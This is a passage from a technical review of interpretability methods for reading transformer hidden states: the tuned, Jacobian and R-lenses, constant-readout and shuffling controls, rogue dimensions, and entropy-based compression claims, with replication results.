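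A constant correction also helps a lens that does use its input. If a lens has average output $\bar q$, multiplying its probability for each token $v$ by $\bar p(v)/\bar q(v)$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 lowers the average KL divergence by at least $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q)$, the lens's original bias. (Before rescaling, the multiplied probabilities sum to 1 on average over contexts. The logarithm of that sum therefore averages to at most 0, so rescaling can't cancel the gain.) For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, this correction would lower the divergence by at least 4 to 5 bits per token without extracting anything new from the hidden states.

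The tuned lens can't make exactly this correction, because it adds a vector with a few thousand coordinates to the hidden state rather than a separate number to each of 50,000 or more logits. But a single vector can come close. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found a vector in every model family they examined (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia) that, when multiplied by the unembedding matrix, reproduces how often each token occurs in a large collection of text. If $b_\ell$ points in roughly this direction and is much longer than $A_\ell h_\ell$, the hidden state hardly affects the normalized sum, and the lens returns approximately the overall token frequencies.

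Such a constant would probably also transfer well from a base model to its fine-tuned version, so the Vicuna result is weaker evidence of a shared encoding than it seems. In GPT-2, even the logit lens includes part of this correction. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a correlation of 0.656 between a token's log frequency and the constant that GPT-2's final normalization contributes to its logit. Another blog post, *LogitLens without bias (GPT2)*, argues that this constant doesn't belong in an analysis of what a hidden state represents.

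### Early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that a constant accounts for the tuned lens's advantage in early layers. In layers 0 to 33, roughly the first third of the network, the two lenses almost never had the same top token, and the KL divergence between their outputs was high.

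To find where the two lenses differ, Gurnee and colleagues compared the vectors that each uses to score the same token. The logit lens uses the token's column of the unembedding matrix, and the tuned lens uses that column combined with the translator's matrix. The two vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 in these layers, so the translator's matrix barely changed the direction of the token's vector. Removing the learned constant from the trained tuned lens reduced its KL divergence from the logit lens to nearly zero.

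That last result is much stronger evidence than the cosine. A cosine of 0.9 allows a perpendicular part about half as long as the parallel one, and a direction shared by all the columns could inflate the average. The KL comparison avoids both problems because it measures the lenses' outputs, which were nearly the same for the logit lens and the tuned lens without its constant.

Gurnee and colleagues' measurements show that the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in these layers comes from a constant. This does not establish their conclusion that the tuned lens is "ignoring the input", because adding a constant can make a hidden state easier to read. In the two-word model, for example, adding $(-2, 0)$ was enough for the lens to distinguish the two texts. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, similarly notes that bias terms may align the coordinates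 of different layers or encode learned priors.

In Sonnet 4.5's early layers, a prior based on word frequency seems more likely, since none of the lenses Gurnee and colleagues tried produced meaningful readouts there. Either way, lower perplexity in these layers isn't evidence that the matrix has learned to decode them. Weight decay may also have kept the matrix close to the identity, its starting point, if the researchers used it as in the original code and changing the matrix could improve predictions only slightly.

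The result doesn't seem to apply to every model. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained translators on the smallest GPT-2. Each translator has a learned constant and a matrix equal to the identity plus a correction of limited rank. A rank-1 correction depends only on the hidden state's component along one direction. The table gives averages over all 12 layers, with the KL divergence in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

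| Correction to the identity | KL from the model's output | Same top token as the unrestricted lens |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 1.037 | 47% |
| Rank 8 | 0.799 | 57% |
| Rank 64 | 0.600 | 70% |
| Unrestricted | 0.543 | 100% |

A lens with an identity matrix and a constant should do no better than the rank-1 version, so the learned matrix roughly halves the KL divergence that a constant alone would leave. The matrix mattered most in early layers. Even at rank 64, the top token matched the unrestricted lens's only 57% of the time at layer 0, compared with 89% at the last layer. The difference from Sonnet 4.5 could be due to model size or to training, since Pettyjohn and colleagues used no weight decay.

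The matrices are also harder to interpret than their predictions. The unrestricted matrix's deviation from the identity was far from low-rank, since the best rank-64 approximation captured only 59% of its squared size. Yet a translator trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the unrestricted lens's KL divergence at the last layer. Very different matrices can thus give nearly the same predictions, which is another reason to compare lenses by their outputs.

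### Constant-only, shuffled and untrained controls

Training only the lens's constant would measure the baseline directly. With $A_\ell$ fixed at zero, training finds the best readout that ignores its input. With $A_\ell$ fixed at the identity, the result shows how much a constant improves the logit lens, and any further gain from the full tuned lens comes from the matrix. No published study seems to report this control for each layer, though Pettyjohn and colleagues' rank-1 version comes closest. Belrose and colleagues use the identity version as a step in constructing the tuned lens, but their published comparisons are between the logit lens and the full tuned lens. Gurnee and colleagues did the reverse and removed the constant from a trained lens.

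Checking the average output isn't a substitute, because the best constant readout, which gives the same probabilities for every input, would match the final layer's average perfectly. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that the tuned lens's average probabilities at intermediate layers of Pythia-6.9B match those of the final layer, and concludes from this that the lens doesn't give frequent tokens too much probability.

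Shuffling hidden states between texts would show whether the tuned lens uses its input. The test would apply the trained lens to hidden states from the same layer but from unrelated texts, then compare the results with the model's output for the original texts. If shuffling hardly changed the KL divergence, the lens would be acting as a constant readout, whereas a sharp rise would mean it uses something specific to each text, as in the two-word model. This test could settle whether the tuned lens ignores its input in Sonnet 4.5's early layers, but no one seems to have published it for the tuned lens.

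Beating a constant baseline still doesn't prove that a layer contains a prediction, because part of the prediction may come from the translator. An early hidden state identifies the current token, and a translator trained on millions of tokens can learn which words usually follow it. Researchers can measure this effect by training a translator on hidden states from an untrained network, which also identify the current token but contain nothing learned.

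This control should still use the trained model's unembedding matrix and target distribution. Liu and colleagues found that an untrained unembedding matrix has no direction that reproduces token frequencies well, and that in Pythia such a direction emerges within the first few hundred training steps. A lens on a completely untrained network would therefore lack even the frequency baseline, which would make the trained network look better than it should.

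In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) largely avoided the frequency problem by training small transformers on invented biographies, with each person's birth city, university, employer, major and birth date drawn uniformly at random. With 200 equally likely cities, a constant readout has an expected loss of at least $\log_2 200 \approx 7.64$ bits. They score a lens by how many bits it improves on a uniform guess, so a positive score has to come from the hidden state.

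Massoli and colleagues trained the lenses on the correct answers instead of the model's output, using 60% of the people. They tested the lenses on another 35%, whose biographies the model had also learned, and on the remaining 5%, whom the model had never seen. In ordinary 11-layer models, the average score over the five attributes became positive at layer 3 when the data contained 20,000 people and at layer 7 when it contained 100,000. For the unseen people, it stayed negative at every layer. This is good evidence that the lens was reading facts stored in the model, although the researchers caution that their controls don't rule out that fitting the lens adds information.

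Their looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times, show that an improvement over the logit lens can be misleading. In eight such models, the logit lens, which uses the model's own output step, scored between −94.1 and −1.2 bits after the first pass through the block, while the tuned lens scored between −0.6 and 5.3 bits. So in at least one model, the tuned lens was clearly better than the logit lens but still worse than a uniform guess.

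### When a closer match is less useful

Even a tuned lens that reads the hidden state may be the wrong tool for some purposes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used both lenses on Gemma-2-2B to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states to change the model's output. The layer where the logit lens was most accurate was the best or nearly the best choice for four of five groups of tasks. The tuned lens identified the best layer for only one. For analogies, its choice was three layers too early, and steering there had only 8% of its best effect. The study's explanation is that the added vector reaches the output through the model's own normalization and unembedding matrix, without a translator.

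The tuned lens is also limited by its training target. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* points out that the lens's objective penalizes disagreement with the model's final output. The paper examines such disagreements in chess puzzles that the network solves at an intermediate layer but gets wrong in the end. If a middle layer contains the winning move and later layers discard it, training pushes the lens to show the losing move instead.

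## Does the Jacobian lens read early layers better?

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how small changes to a hidden state affect later hidden states, and uses the result to translate the state into output coordinates. It isn't trained to match the model's final output, a target that can make a lens hide what an intermediate layer contains. The Jacobian lens recovers words that the other lenses miss around the middle of the network, but its readouts of the earliest layers are also noisy.

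### A table of slopes

The Jacobian of a function with several inputs and outputs is a table of slopes. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes when input $j$ changes very slightly. In the rotating version of the two-word model, the later layers turn a middle state $(x, y)$ into the final state $(y, -x)$. Raising $y$ by 0.01 raises the first final coordinate by 0.01, and raising $x$ by 0.01 lowers the second by 0.01. The Jacobian is therefore $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$, and multiplying a middle state by it gives the correct final state.

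A transformer is nonlinear, so its slopes differ from text to text, and Gurnee and colleagues average them:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, with all positions $t$ and all $t' \geq t$. Later positions matter because attention can carry information from one token to later ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped at the hidden state before the last layer because including that layer sometimes added noisy tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the public code also skips the first 16 positions of each text because they act as attention sinks.

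The lens multiplies a hidden state by this matrix and then decodes it as usual:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. For a single position, the update rule shows what the logit lens leaves out. Since $h_L = h_\ell + S_\ell$, where $S_\ell$ is everything the remaining layers add,

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial S_\ell}{\partial h_\ell}$$

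The logit lens keeps the $I$ and ignores how the later layers respond to $h_\ell$.

The formula has no constant term, so the Jacobian lens can undo a rotation but can't correct the bias that comes from leaving out the later layers' average update. In the other version of the two-word model, the later layers add $(-2, 0)$ to every state. Adding a constant doesn't affect the derivative, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix and the lens makes the same mistake as the logit lens, reading "cat" for both texts.

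### Finding the step between question and answer

To compare the three lenses on Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues collected six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known concept that is neither in the prompt nor the predicted next token. The sets covered two-step factual questions, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, prompts involving several languages, arithmetic, rhyming poems and misspelled words. A concept counted as found at $k$ if it was among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. They combined the success rates for different values of $k$ into one score for each lens.

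The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for the factual questions and the evocative passages, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing from the passages or the poems. In those two sets, the next token was a period or a line break, which gives no hint of the concept.

This score counts a concept found only near the output as much as one found near the input, so it isn't direct evidence about early layers. Individual examples are more informative. For a question with the answer "red" and the intermediate step "Mars", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below 58% of the network's depth it returned fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% depth onward.

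The researchers also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the hidden states. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output distribution, measured by KL divergence, about twice as much as removing either of the others. Part of this gap could arise because the Jacobian lens is built from slopes and so favors directions to which the output is sensitive. In a more specific test, the researchers swapped one intermediate concept for another. The model's answer changed to the one implied by the new concept substantially more often with the Jacobian lens's directions than with the others. This held for three sizes of Claude model.

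The order reversed when the lenses were compared on how closely they matched the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens.

The same lens can be best at one task and worst at the other. Suppose, for example, that a small push along the "Mars" direction raises the logit of "Mars" by 1 in 90 of 100 contexts. In the other ten, where the answer should be a color, it raises the logit of "red" by 3 instead. The average effect is 0.9 for "Mars" and 0.3 for "red", so the Jacobian lens reads "Mars" even where the model will answer "red". A lens trained on the model's output would have to show "red" in those ten contexts. The tuned lens is therefore better for finding when the model settles on its answer, while the Jacobian lens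 suits a search for the intermediate steps.

### The first third of the network

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, no two of the three lenses agreed. The Jacobian lens's token vectors lay in a low-dimensional subspace, so they were nearly orthogonal to those of the other lenses.

Such a narrow subspace limits the readouts a lens can produce. In the extreme case, $J_\ell$ has only one output direction, $u$, so $J_\ell = uv^\top$ and $J_\ell h = (v\cdot h)\,u$. Normalization removes the length of this vector, leaving only its sign to vary between texts, so the lens can return only two rankings of the vocabulary. The real matrices aren't this extreme, but the fewer directions they use, the more similar their readouts will be across texts.

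The improvement over the logit lens began a little later. Between about 38% and 58% of the depth, the cosine between the two lenses' vectors rose from near 0 to around 0.7, but their top tokens still mostly differed. In this range, the Jacobian lens most often revealed concepts that the logit lens missed. This advantage then gradually shrank, and in the last few layers all three lenses agreed.

Noisy early readouts could mean that these layers don't yet contain anything resembling a word, or that they do and the lens misses it. The blog post *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers* argues for the second explanation. Its R-lens changes how gradients are propagated back through the network, to stop errors from building up over many layers. It treats the divisor in the normalization steps applied to the residual stream and the nonlinear factor of the activation function as constants,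 and it splits the effect evenly between the two multiplied parts of the feed-forward block. The results are no longer true gradients, but the model's computation stays the same.

On most of the open models in the post, the R-lens found intermediate concepts more often than the Jacobian lens in the first half of the layers. The gain was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and absent on the smallest model of each architecture tested. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" for the token "sushi" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens showed it only at layer 14. In a test with 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens's directions usually lowered accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens's.

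The post concludes that early layers do contain such concepts. But "Japan" at layer 2 could also come from the lens's matrix, which averages the effects of all the later layers. If those layers tend to turn "sushi" into "Japan", the matrix can do the same to a hidden state that identifies only the word "sushi". Removing the "Japan" direction might then hurt accuracy because it also removes part of the representation of "sushi". Applying the lens to the bare embedding of "sushi" would help separate the two explanations, since an embedding contains nothing the layers have computed.

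The R-lens's advantage also doesn't apply to every task. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, found that using the R-lens for its own task brought no improvement in early layers.

### When is an average slope the best linear readout?

Nothing guarantees that the average of many local slopes describes the network as a whole. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a condition under which it does. Let $f(h)$ be the average late hidden state that follows from $h$. The best linear predictor of $f(h)$, in the sense of least squares, has the slope

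$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $h$. If $p$ is the probability density of $h$, integration by parts turns the average Jacobian into

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,(\nabla\log p(h))^\top\big]$$

For a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$, the gradient $\nabla\log p(h)$ is $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. The right-hand side then becomes exactly $W^*$. For any other distribution, the gradient has an extra part $r(h)$, and the two slopes differ by

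$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h)-\mathbb{E}[f(h)])\,r(h)^\top\big]$$

The average slope and the least-squares slope can differ greatly even in one dimension. For example, $f(h) = h^3$ has slope $3h^2$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both 3. If $h$ instead forms two tight clusters at −1 and 1, as some rogue dimensions do, the average slope is still 3 but the least-squares slope is 1. The least-squares slope describes $f$ better in this case, because $h^3$ is nearly equal to $h$ at both clusters.

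Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the errors from nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian data were both smaller in layers closer to the output. They offer this as an explanation for the lens's failure in early layers. This explanation fits the noisy readouts, but the error they measure is the lens's distance from the best linear predictor of late hidden states. The results on Sonnet 4.5 show that a lens can predict the output poorly and still be the best at finding intermediate steps.

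Other tokens make the Jacobian differ from a regression slope even if all the data are Gaussian. Suppose a late state is $y = h + c$, where $c$ comes from another token in the same text and averages $h/2$ for a given $h$. The Jacobian with respect to $h$ holds $c$ fixed, so it is 1. A regression of $y$ on $h$ also picks up the part of $c$ that varies with $h$, so its slope is 1.5. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, makes a similar point about the tuned lens, that a regression includes whatever tends to accompany a concept or follow from it, whereas a tiny change to the activation shows more directly what the concept itself does.

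The Gaussian theory probably can't explain why the lens works in practice. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that hidden states are far from Gaussian because of outlier dimensions and massive activations. They ask instead which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they write the strength of the averaged response as a product:

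$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the response in individual cases. The factors $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ run from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the response is across later token positions and across contexts. If a push along $v$ raises a coordinate by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest, $\rho_c$ is 0 and the lens doesn't show the direction, even though the model may rely on it in every context. A concept's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it. With few exceptions, Ostrow and colleagues correctly predicted how the lens would rank directions in small two-layer transformers, but they haven't tested the theory on a full-size language model.

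Averaging can also dilute useful slopes with many small, noisy ones. When Yan and colleagues kept only the 20% of position pairs with the largest slopes, the number of layer and position combinations that showed an intermediate concept rose from 18.7 to 22.1 per prompt. Keeping only 1% lowered it to 16.5.

### Replications on open models

The invited review reports that its author and collaborators replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. But in some prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so in those cases the model may hold a general association with France, for example, instead of first finding the country and then its capital. The review calls this explanation unlikely overall because Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept was clearly more effective in the relevant layers.

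An online chapter, *The Jacobian lens*, ran the six prompt sets on a small open model. The Jacobian lens scored higher than the logit lens on all of them, with 0.78 against 0.43 for misspelled words. The first third of the layers was noisy again. This score, like the original, uses the best rank across layers, so it supports the claim about intermediate concepts more than any claim about early layers.

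*JLence*, an independent implementation, covers four smaller models. Its checks confirmed that the identity matrix reproduces the logit lens exactly. In its main example, the model must name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The table shows where each lens began to rank "Paris" highly, counting the top token as rank 0.

| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rank 2–4 in layers 7–13 | Around layer 22 |
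| Qwen2.5-7B | Rank 11–61 in layers 8–10 | Around layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rank about 89 in layers 7–8 | Around layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Rank 0 by layer 25 | Layer 31 |

The gap is large, but the example is a poor test of two-step reasoning because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The prompt also ends with "the city of", so a lens could rank Paris fairly high just by listing well-known cities. The rank of "Paris" after the same question about the Colosseum would be a useful null baseline.

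*JLence* also measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens matched 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the logit lens did as well or better in the middle layers. The Jacobian lens's poor next-token score on Sonnet 4.5 therefore doesn't generalize to every model and layer.

A related claim did not replicate. Gurnee and colleagues report that suppressing the content the lens picks out impairs complex reasoning but leaves fluent speech largely intact. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, removing the 40 leading directions lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for a random subspace of the same size. That test used a fixed set of directions, but in the two Qwen models *JLence* chose them separately for each input, and removing them still did no more damage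 than removing random ones. The original results come from much larger models, where the effect may be stronger, so these tests are only weak evidence against them.

### Frequent tokens and false wins

An attempt to replicate the method on the two smallest GPT-2 models failed. On 60 test prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. The median rank it gave that token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43.

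This result is weak evidence about intermediate concepts, because the test mainly scored next-token recovery, and the Jacobian lens was also the worst at that on Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. Sample size probably wasn't the main problem. Refitting on 150 texts instead of 30 changed almost nothing, and on Sonnet 4.5 a Jacobian lens fit on only ten texts beat the other lenses at finding concepts. The result on later tokens is harder to dismiss, because the Jacobian lens should have an advantage there, but it also lost at predicting each of the next five tokens.

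Leaving out the first positions of each text helped far more than adding data. The average of the early layers' median ranks improved from 8,320 with no positions skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped. The slopes at the start of a text had evidently distorted the average slope, but even without them the lens did worse in the comparison at every layer.

One variant of the Jacobian lens, which set all but the largest 1% of the matrix's entries to zero, did seem to beat the logit lens, scoring higher at 7 of the 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries were in two of GPT-2's known rogue dimensions, whose values vary little with the meaning of the text, so the lens gave nearly the same output for any prompt.

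A constant readout can do well on rank scores because a few tokens make up much of any text. If the 100 most common tokens account for half of all positions, a fixed list sorted by frequency has a median rank of at most 100. That would beat a lens that does read the hidden state but has a median rank of 400. Counting the distinct top tokens or shuffling hidden states between texts reveals a constant readout. Tests with intermediate concepts are less vulnerable, because a word like "Mars" is rarely near the top of a frequency list.

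Tokens that repeat across layers can cause problems even when they aren't common ones. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the lenses to find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B, by decoding how fine-tuning had changed the weights. For a model trained to bring up whales, switching from the logit lens to the Jacobian lens improved the median rank of whale-related tokens across layers from 158 to 15.5. But when the layers were combined into one list, the switch worsened the rank from 62 to 69, because the Jacobian lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. This repetition probably comes from the lens's matrices. An offset in the hidden states can't explain it, since the inputs were weight differences.

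A refined version, the J++-lens, brought the combined rank to 4. It groups similar hidden states, averages the slopes within each group, and weights the groups differently. It also changes the backward calculation much as the R-lens does. Researchers choose the weights so that the lens finds known intermediate concepts, so a good score on similar prompts would partly result from training. The whale test is stronger evidence because the tasks used to choose the weights were unrelated to hidden behaviors.

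## Which published claims based on similarity survive correction?

Nobody seems to have systematically audited published claims about transformer layers, so we can't say what share would survive correction. The closest studies address different questions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the wording of interpretability claims with the evidence behind them, without rerunning any analyses. The wording was stronger than the evidence supported in 99 of 185 claims (53.5%), or 47.0% under more lenient coding. The study codes hedged claims such as "may encode" as unhedged, so these figures reflect what a hurried reader might conclude. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tests how much conclusions depend on defensible choices of analysis, but it examines circuits, the small subnetworks researchers identify as responsible for a task. It reports a flip rate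 of 0.73, and standardizing the most influential choice, the metric, removed only 0.14 of that.

That leaves individual cases, which are a biased sample. Researchers tend to recheck claims they already suspect, and a failed claim makes a more interesting paper. The cases below therefore probably have a higher failure rate than layerwise claims in general.

### Context and word meaning in late layers

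Ethayarajh claimed that words become more context-specific in higher layers. In BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, the similarity between occurrences of the same word fell with depth, and in GPT-2's last layer it was almost zero. He had already corrected these scores by subtracting the average similarity between randomly chosen words in each layer.

A simple model shows why that wasn't enough. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of the layer's offset, a part specific to the word and a part specific to the context. Let $M$, $W$ and $C$ be their mean squared lengths, and assume that the three parts are unrelated and total lengths don't vary much. Two occurrences of the same word share the offset and the word part, while two random words share only the offset. So

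$$\mathrm{SelfSim} \approx \frac{M+W}{M+W+C}, \qquad A \approx \frac{M}{M+W+C}, \qquad \mathrm{SelfSim}-A \approx \frac{W}{M+W+C}$$

The adjusted score still has the offset $M$ in its denominator, so it falls as $M$ grows, even if context matters no more than before. With $W = C = 1$, the score is 0.5 when $M = 0$ and 0.05 when $M = 18$. According to Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements of GPT-2, the highest possible adjusted score, $1-A$, drops from 0.54 at layer 8 to 0.12 at layer 12.

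Dividing the adjusted score by $1-A$ gives $W/(W+C)$, which is 0.5 in both examples. This corrects for the offset, but a rogue dimension that varies with position or punctuation makes $C$ larger, and no adjustment to the final score can undo that.

Timkey and van Schijndel therefore repeated the analysis after deleting the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine at each layer. Occurrences of the same word in GPT-2 and XLNet had seemed no more alike than random tokens, but after the deletion they were clearly more alike, and same-word similarity was consistently high in every layer of all four models tested.

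This is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-2's last layer is almost maximally context-specific. It is weaker evidence against a milder increase in context-specificity, since similarity can stay high at every layer and still fall with depth. Some of the deleted coordinates also vary with a token's position, which is a kind of context, so deleting them may hide some real context effects. The replication didn't include ELMo.

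Ethayarajh also reported that similarity between words in the same sentence differs across models. In BERT, these words became less alike in upper layers, and in GPT-2 they were no more alike than random words. After the five coordinates were deleted, similarity within a sentence rose steadily with depth, and the models' curves looked much more alike. Most of the apparent difference between BERT and GPT-2 therefore came from those coordinates.

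Another of Ethayarajh's findings probably has the same weakness, although the replication didn't cover it. He estimated that a single fixed vector could explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states. He calculated this by taking the share of squared length along the best single direction for one word and subtracting the same share for random words. In the model above, with $M = 18$ and $W = C = 1$, that gives $19/20 - 18/20 = 5\%$, even though the word part accounts for half of what remains once the offset is removed. He also found that fixed vectors built from these directions outperformed the older GloVe and FastText vectors on many word benchmarks, which would be surprising if the fixed part of a word's representation were negligible.

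A related claim is that late layers lose word meaning. In 2020, Bommasani and colleagues reported that similarities in the final layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet had little or no correlation with human ratings. As described earlier, this result did not hold after standardization for word vectors averaged over many sentences.

Timkey and van Schijndel connect their result to three other reports of decline in late layers, but the word ratings don't establish whether rogue dimensions caused those declines. One report found that a cosine-based score for translations agreed much less with human judges when it used final layers. Another found that the middle layers of GPT-2 reflected people's assumptions about who caused an event, while the final layers obscured them. Rogue dimensions could explain both findings, since the first used cosine and the second used ordinary correlation, which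 is equally sensitive to extreme coordinates. The third report found that BERT's middle layers work best on language-understanding tasks. If that finding comes from trained classifiers, rogue dimensions are a less likely explanation, because a classifier can learn to give them little weight.

### Do middle layers compress information?

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that middle layers often give better text embeddings than the last layer, and that models such as Pythia compress their representations halfway through. They suggested that the compression helps by filtering out noise and keeping what matters.

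Their measure of compression is the entropy of a prompt's hidden states. Stack the hidden states of all tokens in one layer into a matrix $X$ with singular values $\sigma_j$. Then

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the total squared length that lies along the $j$-th principal direction, computed without centering. The entropy is $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits if 100 token vectors have equal lengths and are all at right angles to one another, and 0 if they all lie along one line.

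Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one very long hidden state is enough to make this entropy low. Let $x_0$ be the first token's hidden state and $v = x_0/\|x_0\|$ its direction. The largest squared singular value is the most squared length that any single direction can hold, so it is at least the amount along $v$:

$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; \|Xv\|^2 = \|x_0\|^2 + \sum_{i\neq0}(x_i\cdot v)^2 \;\ge\; \|x_0\|^2$$

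Dividing by the total squared length gives

$$p_1 \ge \frac{\|x_0\|^2}{\|x_0\|^2+\sum_{i\neq0}\|x_i\|^2}$$

Suppose the first token's hidden state has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 30. The first token's squared length is 1,000,000, and the others' squared lengths add up to $99\times900 = 89{,}100$. One direction therefore holds at least $1{,}000{,}000/1{,}089{,}100$, or about 92%, of the total. Even if all 100 hidden states are at right angles to one another, the entropy is only 0.95 bits. Removing the first token raises it to 6.63 bits without changing the other 99.

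Centering doesn't help in this example because subtracting the mean of the 100 hidden states still leaves 92% of the squared length along the first token's direction. Excluding that token is the effective correction.

Real models behave much like the example. In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that entropy fell at the layers where the norm of the first token's vector rose sharply. The layer-to-layer changes in entropy and in this norm had a correlation of −0.9. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy was almost exactly at the upper limit set by that norm.

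They then removed the massive activation in Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. Entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. (They give these values in bits but plot normalized entropy, so the values are probably fractions of the maximum.) In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, where massive activations build up in stages, removing one stage partly restored the entropy and removing all of them eliminated the dip.

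Skean and colleagues' own data fit this explanation. They measured entropy at each step inside a layer and found that it dropped sharply only after a block's output was added back to the residual stream. The outputs themselves were only mildly compressed. We would expect this if the residual stream carries one huge vector from layer to layer.

The dip is therefore a real property of the matrix, but poor evidence that the model compresses what it knows about the text. Each block normalizes every token separately before using it, so a huge first token doesn't shrink the others in the block's input. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they suggest that models use massive activations to compress information. Computing the entropy without the first token would show whether the remaining tokens also become less diverse.

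The claimed link between compression and quality is also doubtful. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that semantic performance is weak near the point of lowest entropy, at about 40% to 60% of the model's depth, where hidden states depend most on which words a text contains. Texts separate cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy has started to rise.

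Skean and colleagues' claim about embeddings doesn't depend on the entropy measure, and it has held up well. They tested every layer on 32 tasks involving classification, clustering and reranking, and the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2% to 16% on average. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated these tests on larger decoders, and performance again peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth. Trained linear classifiers, which can compensate for rogue dimensions, peaked in the same range on a set of science questions. Standardization might still narrow the gap on tasks that use cosine similarity, as it did for word ratings.

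### Stable dictionaries

Similarity scores also underlie claims about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that approximates each hidden state as a combination of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often learn different dictionaries, so it is hard to know which vectors reflect the model. In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which build each dictionary vector as a weighted average of typical data points, and reported that the resulting dictionaries were much more stable across seeds.

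*Ablating Archetypes* identifies two problems with this claim. One is the offset mentioned earlier. In a language model, it gave the cluster centers, which serve as typical data points, an average cosine of 0.362. In an image model, the average was 0.298 before centering and about 0 afterwards. Fel and colleagues describe standardizing their data, but *Ablating Archetypes* reports no such step in their public code.

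Without centering, unrelated cluster centers look closer by 0.30 to 0.36, but centers that are already similar shift much less. The paper concludes that this range applies to any two centers. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of $c$ after centering, and the average cosine before centering is $A$, their original cosine is about $A+(1-A)c$. Skipping centering therefore shrinks their cosine distance from $1-c$ to $(1-A)(1-c)$. With $A = 0.362$, a distance of 1 falls to 0.64, but a distance of 0.2 falls only to 0.13.

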